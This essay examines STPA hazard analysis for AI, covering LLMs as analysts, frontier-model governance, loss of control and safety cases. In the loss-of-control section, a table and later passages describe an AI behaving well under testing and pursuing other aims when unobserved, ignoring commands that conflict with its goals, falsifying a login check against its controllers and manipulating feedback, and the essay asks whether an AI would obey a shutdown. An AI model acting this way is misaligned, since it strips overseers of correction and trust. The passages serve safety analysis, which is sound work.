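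The researchers ran five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. Repeat runs of the other four models mostly gave similar totals, so the differences between models were fairly stable. No safety engineers checked whether the longer lists were more thorough or just more repetitive.

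The instructions given to the AI also affected the results. The researchers wrote 20 requests intended to provoke faults such as inventing safety standards or sounding too certain. Adding 21 rules written for STPA raised the share of fully safe responses from 10 to 80 per cent, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Thomas's simple prompts may therefore have understated ChatGPT's ability.

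Tetteh and colleagues also used STPA on their own tool, so the AI was both the analyst and part of the system being analyzed. They checked whether the models identified eight safeguards, such as keeping a record of every request to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4 together identified all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version identified three. The scores came from keyword matching and were erratic. For example, the GPT-4o pair identified six in a run with no special instructions.

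Newer models have probably made Thomas's two-hour figure obsolete. The five models in the three-system test date from 2024 and 2025, so even that comparison may understate what the best current models can do. But none of these studies showed that a model's analysis was safe to use without expert review. Tetteh and colleagues say that a qualified reviewer must stay involved, but they did not measure how long the review takes. At two minutes each, checking Sonnet 4's 183 unsafe control actions would take about six hours, not including time to look for anything the model missed.

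## Can STPA improve the safety and governance of frontier AI?

The AI systems in the workshop talks each had a fairly narrow job, such as flying a test aircraft or choosing patients for extra care. But people use a single frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to write software, ask about symptoms and draft contracts, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. The argument for applying STPA anyway is that much of what keeps such a model safe lies outside it.

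Suppose a company's tests show that its model refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. Someone still has to notice the one it doesn't refuse, and have the authority to suspend the account or switch off the service. Testing the model alone cannot reveal that the night shift has no such authority, or that the monitoring team's reports never reach the managers who decide on releases. Analysts can find both problems by drawing the control structure. The same diagram would show a command with no feedback if a regulator could fine the company but never saw its incident reports.

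Current research practice is narrower. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate models as separate components, and usually only for accuracy on a particular task. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used STPA on image generators and found problems in how they are developed. Developers often train a model on a dataset that another team collected earlier, with no feedback between the two teams. They might also receive incomplete safety requirements, or have too little time to act on them before a release. A good manager might notice these problems, but nobody would find them by testing the finished image generator.

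### Loss of control as a control problem

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP to loss of control, one of the main fears about advanced AI. In STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within its safety constraints. The paper therefore treats control as lost when a system that has controls comes to operate outside those constraints.

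This definition is much broader than the usual one. The International AI Safety Report, which they quote, uses the phrase only for general-purpose AI that is outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the broader definition, Amazon's robot is out of control whenever it passes too close to a worker, even if it stops a second later. Engineers can then study small, recoverable cases with the same tools as large ones. The drawback is that one term covers both a near miss and a catastrophe.

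Barrett and colleagues used a control structure with a single loop. A human controller, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, sends commands to a system containing an AI and receives feedback from it. The staff can change the AI's standing instructions, replace the model, add safeguards or shut the system down. Barrett and colleagues examined how an advanced AI could cause trouble at each point in the loop.

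| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | Example scenario |
|---|---|---|
| How the controller chooses commands | Safety constraints are missing, vague, outdated or dropped too soon | Staff know they should shut the system down, but the business depends on it |
| The controller's process model | Staff are wrong about the AI's goals or abilities | The AI behaves well during testing and pursues other aims once detection is unlikely |
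| The system containing the AI | It does not carry out commands as intended | The AI obeys only the commands that do not interfere with its own goals |
| The channels for commands and feedback | Messages are late, wrong, missing or not trusted | The AI manipulates the login check so that a real controller looks like an imposter |

They also linked the causes to characteristics of AI, such as deception or speed. An engineer can start from an unsafe command and look for causes, while someone writing regulations can start from a characteristic and see what it might lead to. Some causes are political. For example, a government might relax a rule after a few years without an accident, even though the good record was only luck.

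Barrett and colleagues tried the framework only on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat groups and flag bomb plots to a human officer, while other staff check samples of flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, a controller adds a keyword to the agent's instructions and unexpectedly changes how the agent judges everything else. The team found the framework straightforward to apply and thought many rows of their general table fitted the case. But they had written both the table and the case, and they did not compare the framework with any other. The result is a plausible checklist, but somebody else still needs to try it on a real system.

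The framework also leaves out managers and regulators, except as a source of the constraints that staff enforce. This omission matters because STPA's promise for governance is greatest at those upper levels. The framework also omits groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself and controllers who rely on AI. Barrett and colleagues present the single loop as a first step and list most of these omissions as future work.

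### Adoption by late 2026

As of late 2026, no developer, regulator or standards body appears to have adopted STPA for frontier AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) concluded that the method could complement AI companies' safety frameworks, which then described no systematic way of finding hazards. In 2024, staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute informally used one of Leveson's generic control diagrams as a starting point for some of their work on loss of control.

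A company that wanted to start could follow SAE's standard now, and Google, which builds frontier models, already has engineers with experience of STPA.

### Whose losses count?

The people involved in an STPA have to agree on which losses to prevent. This is easy for an aircraft, since nobody wants it to crash. The National Academies committee kept to this kind of harm, defining safety as protecting the physical well-being of people, property and the environment. It concentrated on machines such as automated vehicles and medical robots, not on chatbots. The committee described the general AI safety debate as broader and less well defined, with concerns that include privacy, fairness and economic inequality. It left these concerns outside its scope but did not dismiss them.

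STPA can cover these wider losses too. Rismani and colleagues explored how far it can do so in three case studies, which they also presented at the 2025 workshop. One was a Dutch system that uses linear regression, a simple statistical model, to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The losses considered included death or injury, loss of patients' privacy and damage to the doctor's reputation. Another was a Canadian project to set insulin doses by reinforcement learning, where the losses included the patient's comfort and autonomy.

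The last case was artists' use of image generators to draw storyboards for videos. Its six losses included creativity and diversity, and none was physical. An image generator's safety filter blocks requests and pictures that it classes as harmful. A stricter filter lets fewer harmful images through but also blocks more legitimate work. Analysts can trace both harmful images and blocked work to the developer who sets the filter's threshold, but STPA gives the developer no way to choose between them. Rismani and colleagues recommend taking losses from published lists of AI harms, industry regulations and research with affected communities. This would produce a fuller list, though people would still disagree about which losses matter most.

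The best reply, though modest, is that analysts have to write their losses down, so other people can see what is missing. In the chat-monitoring case, the only loss that Barrett and colleagues listed was a bomb exploding in a crowded area. They wanted to keep false alarms within design limits, but they did not list harm to an innocent person whom the agent reports as a terrorist. A civil liberties lawyer would have quickly noticed the omission. Barrett and colleagues also point out that disagreement can lead to loss of control, because if governments and companies cannot agree on safety constraints, the staff running a system may have none to enforce.

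### A machine with no fixed job

Rismani and colleagues could not assume that image generators would be used in one particular setting, whereas an analyst studying Amazon's robot can assume that it will be in a warehouse. They found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse because it did not show which hazards anyone could control. Instead, they analysed how an artist makes and publishes one kind of output, which can be controlled through the artist's requests, the filters and the decision to publish.

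The same approach would work for a frontier model, but the developer would need a separate analysis for each important use, and customers think of new uses after release. The analyses would also go out of date. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and wider use can change what a system does faster than anyone changes the safeguards.

A model's role may also differ from the one shown in the diagram, even without deception. The sepsis software only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow its warnings, the software in effect controls them. Deception is harder to deal with, because an AI that can manipulate the feedback can make an unsafe system look safe to everyone above it in the diagram.

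Barrett and colleagues answer that STPA already deals with humans, who are also opaque and sometimes deceptive. They note that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people that is in some ways far more intelligent than any one person. They concede that an AI's speed and capacity for deception may make it a different kind of problem, and leave open whether the framework would work for AI much more capable than humans.

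Analysts could instead assume the worst, as Bowers and Thomas did with their aircraft's neural network. But an agent that writes code and sends emails has so many more ways to cause harm that the same assumption could produce a list too long to use.

Some systems may turn out to be uncontrollable. Barrett and colleagues suggest that analysing such a system could still be worthwhile if it persuaded designers not to build it. I would not count on the diagram to persuade them, because an arrow labelled "shut down" looks the same whether or not the AI would obey.

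Even a sound requirement can be hard to check. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, ask how engineers could be sure that an AI component meets its safety requirements, and leave the question to future research. The National Academies committee judged that, as of the end of 2024, existing mathematical verification methods could not scale up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. Developers can partly avoid this problem by enforcing a constraint outside the model. For example, checking that an agent has no access to the payment system is much easier than proving that the agent would never misuse that access.

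### Ranking risks without probabilities

Engineers traditionally measure risk by combining how likely a failure is with how bad the result would be. A regulator can then set a limit on that risk. STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods, so it gives governments no number to put in a rule. It also gives little help to a company that has 300 loss scenarios and a month until release, and must choose which 30 to deal with first.

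Leveson's group answers that the numbers are unreliable anyway. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of many similar valves, but nobody has a failure rate for flawed software requirements like those behind the Mars Polar Lander crash. Leveson and Thomas add that software connects components in unexpected ways, which undermines the usual assumption that they fail independently.

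This argument is convincing for design errors but less so for the everyday mistakes of machine learning, which people can count. The National Academies committee compared a leading image classifier, which was right 97.0 per cent of the time, with a common safety target of one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is about 30 million times the target, which is a good reason to add radar or another safeguard. However, error counts are reliable only in conditions like those of the test, and they can't cover the worst outcomes people fear from frontier AI, because those have never happened.

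Analysts can rank STPA's findings without guessing likelihoods. In a 2021 thesis listed by MIT, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo ranked them using the effectiveness of the available protections, and demonstrated the method on a planned military-style rotary-wing aircraft programme.

 

That gives engineers an order in which to work, but a government would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held a forum on how STPA relates to probabilistic risk assessment, and concluded that STPA was a suitable complement to their existing work. It seems sensible to combine the two for AI as well, estimating probabilities where there is data to support them and using STPA to find the design errors that those estimates leave out.

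### Incomplete lists and the dispute over safety cases

No analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees it, and the defenders in the Carnegie Mellon wargame missed about half of the attacks. Leveson accepts this and concludes that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is using it wrongly. She said so in a talk at the 2020 workshop, which an attendee described in *All we can do is find problems* (2020). She wants engineers to use hazard analysis during design, while they can still remove the problems they find.

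This puts her at odds with some AI developers and researchers, who now favour safety cases as a basis for deciding whether to deploy a frontier model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) traces the term to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, which she discusses in the slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She and Thomas also object to making this argument after the design is finished, when major changes are expensive and engineers therefore have an incentive to make small patches and argue that the result is safe enough. Both problems could easily arise at an AI company under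 pressure from a release date and close competitors.

Both sides cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called its safety case "riddled with errors" and found that it had missed the key dangers. But he also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) uses this conclusion to argue that safety cases are crucial when engineers use them well. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts some of Leveson's warnings about the limitations of safety cases but says that she did not show that they fail, and that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support her criticism.

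Haddon-Cave was judging what would have happened if people had used the method properly, and almost any method looks better on that assumption. Thomas and Young defended STPA in much the same way after auditing the failing government project. Neither defence shows how often ordinary teams use these methods well under normal pressure.

A developer can use both STPA and a safety case. Engineers have built safety cases from STPA results so that the argument covers the hazards and unsafe commands found in the analysis. A regulator deciding whether to approve a release also needs an argument to judge, which a list of hazards does not provide. Leveson's criticism is still a good guide to preparing that argument. The company should do the STPA while it can still change the design, then ask people with no stake in the release to look for scenarios that the safety case does not address.
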